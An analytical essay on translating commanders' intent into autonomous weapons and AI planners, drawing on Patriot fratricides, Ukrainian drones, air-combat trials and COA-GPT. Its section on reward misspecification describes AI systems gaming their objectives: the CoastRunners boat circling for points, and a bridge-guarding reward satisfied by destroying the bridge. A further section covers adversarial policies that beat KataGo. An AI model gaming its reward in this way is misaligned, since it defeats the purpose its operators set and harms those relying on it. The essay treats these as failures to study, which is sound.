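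Before a mission, a team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would work through scenarios in a simulation, slowing it down for a fast system and speeding it up for a slow one so that people could follow the system's decisions. The team would then set the options and the conditions that trigger them. During the mission, the system would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the matching sequence of actions.

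Devitt proposes this method but reports no trial of it. Her comparison with advance care directives also suggests caution, because she cites extensive evidence that they have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. She replies that people can limit a machine to the functions they are able to plan for, and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. Limiting the functions is a good answer. The fixed agreement is both a strength and a weakness, because the commander may change his mind for good reasons while the machine is out of contact.

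### Time and area limits in American policy

American policy on autonomous weapons also expresses a commander's intentions mainly as limits. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

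A weapon could meet this requirement without representing the intent. People decide what they want and express it as limits on area, time and other factors, and the weapon stays within them. This makes the requirement testable. It also means the weapon's compliance depends on how well the limits match the commander's purpose.

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The launcher at the bridge has a list of models, so it would be an autonomous weapon. Such weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks. The directive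 does not cover mines, so it would not limit those on the far approach.

It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An operation can therefore fail without any unintended engagement, for example if the launcher destroys every tank on the old road while the enemy crosses upstream.

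The case is harder if the division decides to let enemy tanks cross into an ambush but can't reach the launcher. The commander intended the weapon to fire on those tanks when he activated it, but no longer does when it fires. The definition doesn't specify whether his intent at activation or at firing counts.

This wording may change soon. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the update was still pending on 24 July, so the 2023 text remained in force at least until then.

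Congress has also acted, mostly on oversight. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records that the act added provisions on legal reviews to the rules for giving notice of waivers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July 2026.

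Changes outside the directive could matter as much. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that runs the targeting process should itself count as a weapon system. If such software drew up the launcher's target list, a program would do part of the encoding. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. A Bloomberg report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI began to initiate attacks, errors in the encoding would matter more, because nobody would have to decide on each attack before it started.

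### When fewer of the vehicles are hostile

An encoding can also fail because the mix of traffic changes. Suppose the unit uses a classifier to control a barrier on the far road, and soldiers stop and search every vehicle that it flags as military. The classifier flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. If *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles arrive, the expected share of correct flags is

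0.95*m* ÷ (0.95*m* + 0.02*c*)

Between noon and 14:00, 200 vehicles arrive, and ten of them are military. In the next two hours another 200 arrive, but only two are military, because the enemy is holding the rest back for a crossing upstream. The table gives the results to expect on average.

| | Noon to 14:00 | 14:00 to 16:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 10 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles | 190 | 198 |
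| Correct flags | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| False flags | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 71% | 32% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 97.9% | 98.0% |

Each search also holds up the brigade's own vehicles behind the barrier. Suppose a wrong stop sets the withdrawal back as much as a right one helps it. In the first two hours the barrier gains 9.5 and loses 3.8, so it helps. In the next two it gains 1.9 and loses about 4, so it delays the withdrawal it was meant to protect. Nobody has changed the software or the order, and the classifier's overall accuracy has gone up slightly, so an officer who checked only its accuracy would not see the problem.

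A flag alone would never have been enough for the missile launcher. With these error rates, a flag is at least 90 percent likely to be correct only if at least 32 of the 200 vehicles are military. A detector that gives each vehicle its own probability also depends on the mix of traffic. If it accurately gave a vehicle 90 percent in the traffic before 14:00, the correct figure for an identical vehicle in the later traffic is about 63 percent. The encoded threshold of 0.9 therefore depends on an assumption about the traffic that the instructions do not state.

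This is a form of distribution shift, though every vehicle looks just as it did in training. Devitt describes a different failure, in which the enemy fools a sensor with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, and the sensor reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. At the barrier, the enemy can cause a failure just by staying away.

Engineers can partly correct for the change. The classifier should produce about 13 flags in the first two hours and six in the next two, so a program could use the falling rate to estimate how many military vehicles are arriving and adjust its threshold. With so few flags, the estimate would be rough. Department of Defense policy also requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment, and evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Adjusting the threshold or reprogramming the weapon might improve the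 barrier. But an officer who noticed the drop in enemy traffic would also ask where the enemy had gone, which matters more to the withdrawal than setting the threshold correctly.

### Satisfying the objective and defeating the purpose

The launcher follows rules that people wrote. Other systems learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The engineer supplies a reward, a number that measures success, and training makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward omits part of what the engineer wanted, which means the system can meet the stated objective while defeating its purpose.

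OpenAI published a well-known case in 2016. Its researchers had trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game in which people usually try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and the researchers used the score as the reward. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

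An engineer could make the same mistake at the bridge. Suppose the system loses one point for each enemy vehicle that its camera records crossing before 18:00. A system that guards the bridge well can score zero, the best possible total, but so can one that blows up the bridge at noon or covers the camera with smoke. The reward does not favor guarding the bridge over these alternatives, and blowing it up may reach zero more reliably.

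The engineer could add large penalties for stranding friendly troops and for blocking the camera. Each penalty removes a shortcut that somebody has thought of. Unlike the change in traffic at the barrier, this kind of failure can show up in rehearsal, since OpenAI's researchers could watch the boat going in circles. However, the simulation has to include whatever the shortcut would harm. If it contains only a bridge and some enemy vehicles, blowing up the bridge looks like a complete success.

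A planning program can exploit a faulty measure too, even if it hasn't learned by trial and error. If it compares thousands of courses of action using a measure like the one Schadd and colleagues want to compute, it will tend to pick plans that score well only because of a gap in the measure. The commander should therefore see the highest-scoring plan as well as the summary of his intent, because the plan may reveal an omission that the summary doesn't.

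### Who has to understand the intent

The officer and the engineer had to interpret the order at almost every step of encoding it, when they decided where "closed" should apply, which vehicles counted as enemy, and how bad a wrong shot would be. This leaves the launcher with nothing to interpret. Encoding therefore still requires understanding, but earlier and usually from a different person.

Shattuck's company commanders often failed to work out what their battalion commander wanted. A commander who encodes his own intent has the large advantage of not having to guess his own wishes, but he does have to anticipate events. A lieutenant at the bridge at 16:00 has to deal with the floating bridge because it is there, whereas a commander at 11:00 would have had to think of it in advance, along with many other things that never happen. If staff officers and engineers encode the intent for him,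 they have to guess both his wishes and the future.

They can at least do this work away from enemy fire, with expert advice and time to run simulations. Colleagues can review the result, and one encoding can serve a hundred launchers, although any mistake in it will affect them all.

The work requires skills that armies may not have looked for in commanders. Devitt's list includes reasoning about complex hypothetical situations and probabilities, and knowing a machine's logic and the conditions under which it halts. People who are good at this would spend long hours adjusting details in simulation, so she expects that they may differ in temperament from those who command well in battle. She also argues that commanders who are only partly informed about a system cannot be fully responsible for what they authorise it to do. On that view, an engineer who leaves the expected mix of traffic out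 of the briefing weakens both the encoding and the commander's responsibility.

While the launcher is running, somebody also has to keep checking that its instructions still serve the purpose of the operation. The officer who encoded the order at 11:00 knows best what assumptions he made, but by 16:00 he may be out of contact or busy with another order. The unit should therefore assign this job to a particular person before the launcher starts, and give that person a list of the assumptions and the means to switch the launcher off.

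## Evidence from narrow systems in combat and trials

Armed forces have let machines carry out encoded instructions in combat for decades, and enough results are public to check how well this works. A result can show that a system completed its task, that completing the task served the commander's intent, or that the system coped when the task no longer matched the intent. Most published results show only whether the system completed its task. For example, a hit rate counts the targets a weapon struck, but not how many of them the commander still wanted struck.

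### How weak play beats superhuman Go programs

No military task is as well structured as the board game Go, where the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the final score decides the winner. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

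The attacking program does not play Go well. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then gradually surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, so the ring is in danger, but KataGo keeps rating it as safe until it is too late to save. People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. This was the human victory over a machine that Hunter and Bowen cited.

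Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the known attack to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Training attacker and defender against each other repeatedly | 81% |
| Replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design | 78% |

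Most of the new attacks were variants of the same encirclement, so the defended programs had learned to recognise particular examples of it but not the general danger.

The attackers could practise against an exact copy of the program for as long as they liked, which few enemies can do, though an army that captures a weapon with its software intact might come close. KataGo remains superhuman against people who play normally, but its record in normal games was very poor evidence of how it would handle positions that an opponent had deliberately arranged. Go can't test whether a system serves an intent, since winning is the whole purpose of the game. KataGo failed at the task itself, even though it faced no hidden information, faulty sensors or ambiguous orders.

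### Air and missile defence

Shooting down a ballistic missile is messier than Go but still fairly well-structured, because the missile follows a predictable path and the defenders want to destroy every missile that threatens their area. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the U.S. Army's Patriot system uses a radar to detect and identify targets and a computer to manage the launch. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

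Patriot follows rules that engineers wrote, and most of its software uses no machine learning. It is still a narrow system, and it has a longer combat history than any machine-learning system.

Even this task can depend on an assumption that the operators don't know about. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, treats a Patriot's failure to stop a Scud as a fault in how the armed forces develop software. Congress's auditors traced the Dhahran failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its binary approximation of a tenth was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown to

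100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to move often and run the system for only a few hours at a time.

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three crew members.

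The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that several protections had failed at once.

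| Protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The computer recognises anti-radiation missiles by how they fly | The criteria were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land |
| Friendly aircraft answer an encrypted electronic challenge | The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about |
| The battery can check a second, unencrypted code | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
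| Headquarters can supply a wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The crew can hold fire | Their training taught them to engage early and trust the system |

The computer applied its criteria correctly, but they were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was thought to have. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, from the Australian Army's professional education site, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them". According to FlightGlobal, the battery had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. This was good evidence that Patriot could recognise a ballistic missile, but no evidence that it could tell a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile.

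Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode with an apparent target, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F-18 instead.

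A human subordinate would probably have understood that the director only wanted to prepare to fire, or would have asked him. But the system was in a mode where preparing to fire and firing were the same action. This may be the clearest recorded case of a machine carrying out an order exactly and defeating the intent behind it. The director was partly responsible, because he either didn't know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

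Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq War hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18 percent rate unacceptable, though with so few engagements, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so the same two errors amount to about one for every 20,000 flights. Even this small error rate did great harm because friendly traffic was so much more common than enemy traffic. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 to one, and judged that Patriot's largely automatic procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack much better than the conditions it faced.

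Hawley traces the mismatch further back, to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode used Safeguard's logic. Letting the computer run the battle was reasonable in a nuclear war at that altitude, where there would be few friendly aircraft. Patriot's designers used that logic at lower altitudes with more air traffic, where misidentification is much more likely. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in 1992, so he has a stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the procedure.

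After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without approval, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that campaign. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so nobody learned whether approval would have come in time. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly "when test events go off-script". These tests come closer than most to examining whether a system and its crew can cope with a surprise, but he gives no numbers.

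More time to decide might not be enough to prevent mistaken attacks. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a law that would guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for urgent defensive systems. It argued that the Patriot operator had under ten seconds in the Tornado case. The British inquiry puts the crew's decision time at about a minute, twelve times the proposed minimum, and they still fired. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay could therefore have saved the aircraft by giving the crew new information, but they would have learned very little from looking at the same symbol for five more seconds.

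People can also make this mistake without an automatic mode. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that its crew took for anti-ship cruise missiles, and shot one down. Navy investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's data network and its system for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. A human decision adds little protection when it relies on the same broken identification system that an automated system would use.

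Friendly fire remains a problem for air defence. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters in 2026, during the fighting with Iran. U.S. Central Command had not yet given a cause, so the report does not provide evidence for or against automation.

### Terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones

Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last part of its flight, usually after a human pilot has found and confirmed the target. It matters in Ukraine because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, which would make a manually flown drone miss. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video in which a drone loses its signal several times, displays a message that it is waiting for target confirmation, and then locks on.

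One Ukrainian drone module, the TFL-1, costs $50 to $100, according to RBC-Ukraine, less than a tenth of the price of a typical small attack drone. The pilot can track the target manually, hand it over to the AI, or use a neural-network mode intended for armoured vehicles. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone strikes by itself after operators choose the target.

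The most widely repeated hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense published the same figures, so its article is not a second source. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives a different estimate for manual drones. The table lists these figures with other published claims.

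| Manual drones | Drones with automation | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 70–80% | Bondar, for CSIS, March 2025 |
| 30–50% | Around 80%, as a prediction | An unnamed Ukrainian official, to Reuters in 2024, as cited by GZERO Media |
| Not given | 80% | A claim for Ukrainian AI drones in a Forbes headline that Euromaidan Press carried, which added that human pilots remained superior |
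| Not given | Over 70% | Reported in early 2026 for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, with no independent test |
| Not given | Up to four times the manual rate | Reported in early 2026 for the TFL-1, with no independent test |

Bondar describes her figures as a three- to fourfold improvement. That is right if manual drones hit 20 percent of the time, but if they hit 10 percent of the time, the improvement is seven- or eightfold. If the unnamed official's figures for manual drones are a better baseline, Bondar's rates for automated drones are only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. The comparisons also may not measure the same thing. Bondar's figures concern "autonomous navigation", which is broader than guidance in the last stretch, and she notes that precision is not very high where forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius". Units might differ on whether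 a drone that reaches the right trench but misses the dugout counts as a success.

None of these sources gives the number of flights, or the share of drones that the enemy shot down before they could lock on. People with a reason to want good results supplied most of the figures. Even so, terminal guidance probably helps a good deal, because it lets a drone keep steering when jamming cuts its radio link. Armies have also kept buying it. Trench Art, an online publication about the war, reports that small attack drones received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026.

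The pilot does nearly all the interpreting, and the drone acts on the result only briefly. A drone that locks on at two kilometres and flies at 100 kilometres per hour arrives in 72 seconds. If the target vehicle's crew climb out with their hands up in that time, and jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone off. The strike would still count towards the hit rate. None of the figures measures how many targets the pilots would have spared if they had kept control to the end.

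Some drones can also respond when their navigation fails. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes one that can return home or fly through the jammed area until it picks up satellite navigation again. Both responses are sensible, but the drone would need information about the target's importance to choose between them as a commander would. A unit at the bridge might accept losing ten drones to stop a bridging column, but none to photograph an empty road.

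### When the data stop matching the war

Target recognition becomes less accurate as the enemy adapts. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers have extended its range in combat from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and their software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool people. But the models need constant new data from the front to stay accurate. This is distribution shift, some of which the enemy causes deliberately. The hit rates in the table therefore apply to particular software used against particular Russian tactics, and may no longer hold a few months later.

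A change of place can also cause the shift. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, first trained its vision software on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American staff wanted to use the software to track refugee movements. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, the staff found it would not be useful there until they added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data.

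The remedy worked because people noticed the problem and had time to collect new images. Maven's analysts could check its output against the images, and no weapon fired while they did. A drone's developers have more trouble finding out why a strike failed, because the drone usually doesn't come back. They may see only that fewer drones are hitting, which could be due to new camouflage, stronger jamming, bad weather or less experienced pilots.

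### Air combat

A dogfight is less structured than the last minute of a drone's flight because the opponent reacts to every move, though the goal is still easy to state. In 2020, software from Heron Systems won all five rounds against an F-16 pilot in DARPA's simulated contest. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do. With hits rewarded and no lives at risk, the program also made head-on gun attacks at distances that American training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

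Programs like this learn by reinforcement learning, and their developers train them in simulators because they crash often while learning. The method has an impressive record in games. Schadd, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, mention a program that outperformed 99.8 percent of ranked StarCraft II players. That program played the same game it had trained on, whereas a program trained in a flight simulator must then fly a real aircraft, which may behave differently. Schadd, Berman and colleagues also find that most defence research on the method has focused on autonomous agents such as drones, and much less of it on helping people decide.

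DARPA tested that step with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned programs flew it on 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 at up to 1,200 miles per hour, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

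The flights are good evidence that a learned program can fly a real fighter close to another aircraft without breaking the safety limits, which the 2020 contest could not show. They are weak evidence that it can adapt, because the engineers chose the opponent, the airspace and the starting positions, and changed nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight on average. After the first flights, DARPA reported that the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations, as expected. Between flights, people dealt with these differences, but in a war the program would have to deal with them in the air.

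Saab and the German company Helsing ran tests of air combat at longer range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles. On three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Helsing's program, Centaur, manoeuvred a Gripen E and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight it flew against a real Gripen D, and the companies varied the starting distances, speeds and angles. They also cut off data from the command network to test how well Centaur performed without it. This is a useful test of robustness because a real enemy would try to cut off that data too. But the companies chose the disruptions, reported the results themselves and released no win rate.

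In a later Australian trial, in December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with a live air-to-air missile, according to Boeing. A crewed fighter found and tracked the target, and an operator aboard a command aircraft authorised the shot. The MQ-28 had to move into position and fire. The trial showed that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a demanding task as part of a team while people decide what to attack and whether to attack it.

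None of these trials, as their organisers describe them, included a fight that the program should have refused. Suppose a commander sends a fighter to protect a tanker aircraft, and an enemy pilot turns away to draw the fighter off while a second enemy approaches the tanker. A program that has learned to win dogfights will tend to chase the first aircraft, and may shoot it down, whereas an experienced escort pilot would let it go. A trial could easily include this situation by adding a second enemy aircraft and changing the plan without telling the program's developers.

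### Swarms and uncrewed boats

Machines that have to coordinate face an even less structured task, because each one's situation depends on what the others do. In a DARPA programme on urban swarms, the company Raytheon BBN had a single operator direct 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles in exercises at Fort Campbell in Kentucky in 2021. The operator picked from tactics that the developers had prepared, such as surrounding or searching a building, and the software assigned vehicles and routes. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues measured the operators' workload and estimated that it was too high only about 3 percent of the time. The exercises were a good test of whether one person can supervise a hundred machines, but not of whether the machines would choose a different tactic when the chosen one stopped serving the mission.

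Swarms in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred attacks. A typical group was one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, although the company had tested 25 drones together. People chose the target area, and the drones worked out among themselves which would drop its bombs and when. This let a crew of three do work that would otherwise need nine. The drones can re-plan to a limited extent, since another bomber can take over if one runs low on power. But they all attack the area they are given, and only the crew knows why it was chosen.

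Uncrewed boats have done worse in American tests. During an exercise off California in the summer of 2025, one stalled because of a software fault. While officials were trying to fix it, a second boat from another company ran into its side and went over its deck. Reuters reported the collision that August, along with an accident some weeks earlier in which an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Others rescued the captain from the water. People familiar with the tests blamed communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers.

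The Wall Street Journal reported another failure that November. In a Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats using the company Anduril's software stopped carrying out their orders. They had rejected their inputs and gone idle, as they were designed to do when something went wrong. Sailors warned in a report that the boats were a danger to other vessels and could cause deaths. Anduril regards failures in testing as a normal part of development, which is fair for a new system, and the armed forces need to find such faults before a war. Lewis (2018) had warned in *AI and Autonomy in War* that armed forces may concentrate on a new capability and neglect what they need to use it safely.

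The boats failed at something much more basic than understanding a commander's purpose, so their failure is not evidence that purpose is the hard part. But they add a case in which stopping is unsafe, because a boat that stops inside a moving formation becomes an obstacle and makes every other boat's route out of date. To stop safely, each boat needs some information about what the others are doing and where they have to be.

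Testing whether such boats serve an intent would take a further step. The Navy could order ten of them to guard a channel so that a convoy can leave harbour, then send the convoy out by a different channel and report its new course to the boats without giving them new orders. Boats that stayed in the first channel would complete their assigned task but fail to protect the convoy. The press accounts of these exercises don't describe a change of this kind, and the Navy has good reason to fix other faults first while boats still collide or ignore direct commands.

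## Evidence from language models that plan and take plain-language orders

In those trials, people decided what each machine should do and wrote it in a form the machine could execute. Developers now want general-purpose models to do much of that work. They are trying a setup in which a language model reads an order in ordinary English, breaks it into tasks and passes these to narrow systems that carry them out. If this works, a commander could state an intent and software would turn it into instructions for the machines.

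### The bridge order in the hands of a language model

Scout AI, a Californian company, has built such a system, called Fury. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury reads each vehicle's technical documentation, builds a mission plan from a language prompt and submits it for approval. It then gives each vehicle its task, monitors progress and adjusts the plan. It writes instructions in the format each vehicle's existing software accepts, so engineers don't have to change the flight controllers. The language model fills the slots that formal languages for orders left to a person or another program.

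Suppose the unit at the bridge has the missile launcher and two reconnaissance drones, and the commander reads the order aloud. A good plan would use the launcher to guard the far road and one drone to watch it. The plan might also send the second drone along the river to look for other crossings, though nobody ordered this. The model could add this task because the order mentions the withdrawal, and because its training text describes many armies that crossed a river where nobody expected them. Simpler software that matches set phrases to set commands would not add the task, because no phrase in the order corresponds to it.

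The model can also misread the order, and the table shows where errors could enter.

| Step | What should happen | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech becomes text | "Until eighteen hundred" becomes a time | It becomes a distance of 1,800 metres |
| The model interprets the order | "Closed" applies only to enemy vehicles | The model closes the bridge to the brigade too |
| The model divides the work | One drone looks for other crossings | Both drones watch the bridge, and the withdrawal drops out of the plan |
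| The model writes each machine's instructions | The launcher covers the far road | The launcher covers the near road, where the brigade is |
| The narrow systems act | The detector distinguishes enemy tanks from the brigade's | It takes a captured truck for a friendly one |
| The machines report back | A drone reports trucks carrying bridge sections | The drone's detector has no such category and reports "six trucks" |

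If each of the six steps went right 98 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would go right about 89 percent of the time. An officer who checks the plan could catch errors in the first four steps before anything moves, but this depends on how the plan is shown to him. A launcher pointed at the wrong road is obvious on a map but easy to miss in a written summary.

Errors in sensing and reporting happen later, when the officer may be out of contact. They also limit what the model can do, however broad its training. Even a model that can describe floating bridges in detail receives no sign that the enemy is building one if it depends on a drone whose detector recognises only trucks. Engineers could send it the raw video instead, but that requires a good radio link, which the enemy will try to jam.

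### COA-GPT and its simulated river crossing

Some writers already expect language models to do more than drafting tasks. Military Strategy Magazine describes speculation that commanders will carry out machine-made strategies that are valid but that they cannot understand, and notes that such arguments depend on the assumption that language models are suitable for military planning. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) was an early test of that assumption. The two U.S. Army researchers used 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so their results are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they published enough detail to show what such a test measures.

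The test scenario was Operation TigerClaw, in which an American task force attacks across a river and seizes an objective on the far side. It runs in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, whose units stand in for tanks, infantry and aircraft. The attackers have 16 units and the defenders 17. The language model received the mission in a sentence, the coordinates of four bridges, some excerpts from doctrine and the exact position of every unit on both sides. It then ordered each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The units followed these commands until the battle ended.

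The game's built-in program controlled the enemy. Enemy ground units moved to fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with two kinds of reinforcement-learning program and a human expert. One program had learned from a human demonstration and then 112,000 simulated battles. The expert played the scenario 15 times, directing the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout. For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. They recorded the losses on both sides and a total score. The score rose by ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge.

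Even without human feedback or training on the scenario, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning programs. A version that also received a map image did about as well as those programs. After two rounds of feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of the expert's average score. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it gave its orders only once, at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle.

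The result is impressive for a model that wrote its plans in seconds, but it rests on few plans. Each average covers 50 runs, ten for each of five plans. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so runs of the same plan turn out much alike, and the 50 runs are closer to five independent trials. The researchers write that COA-GPT adapts to new terrain and forces without retraining, but they tested it on only one map and left other terrain to future work.

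The COA-GPT paper concludes that the model's plans fit the commander's intent, but the experiment supports this only in a weak sense. The stated mission is to cross the river, destroy the enemy and seize the objective, with no reason given. The human feedback was two instructions that the researchers used for every plan. One was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The other was to send the scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force between the two enemy artillery units. Because both instructions were tasks, following them showed that the model could accept a correction, but the person who wrote them had already interpreted the intent.

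The score isn't a good measure of intent either. If all 16 units crossed and destroyed all 17 enemy units without loss, they would get 330 points, whether or not any of them reached the objective. And since losing a unit subtracts as many points as destroying one adds, an even exchange of losses leaves the score unchanged, even when the commander needs his force intact for the next day's battle.

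In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian officer Gallitelli (2025) criticises COA-GPT's use of enemy losses to measure plans, comparing it to the body count that American officials used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated their figures to please their superiors, and in a later survey only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. He argues that a plan that kills the most enemies may look best even though a better plan would go round them and avoid unnecessary losses.

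Gallitelli also argues that COA-GPT has a "closed ontology", because it works in a world without friction or false information and assumes that every unit's position is known. Its plans may therefore be perfect for the simulation but fail in a real battle. He still values its speed and its ability to offer a staff dozens of plans when they would normally have time for two or three.

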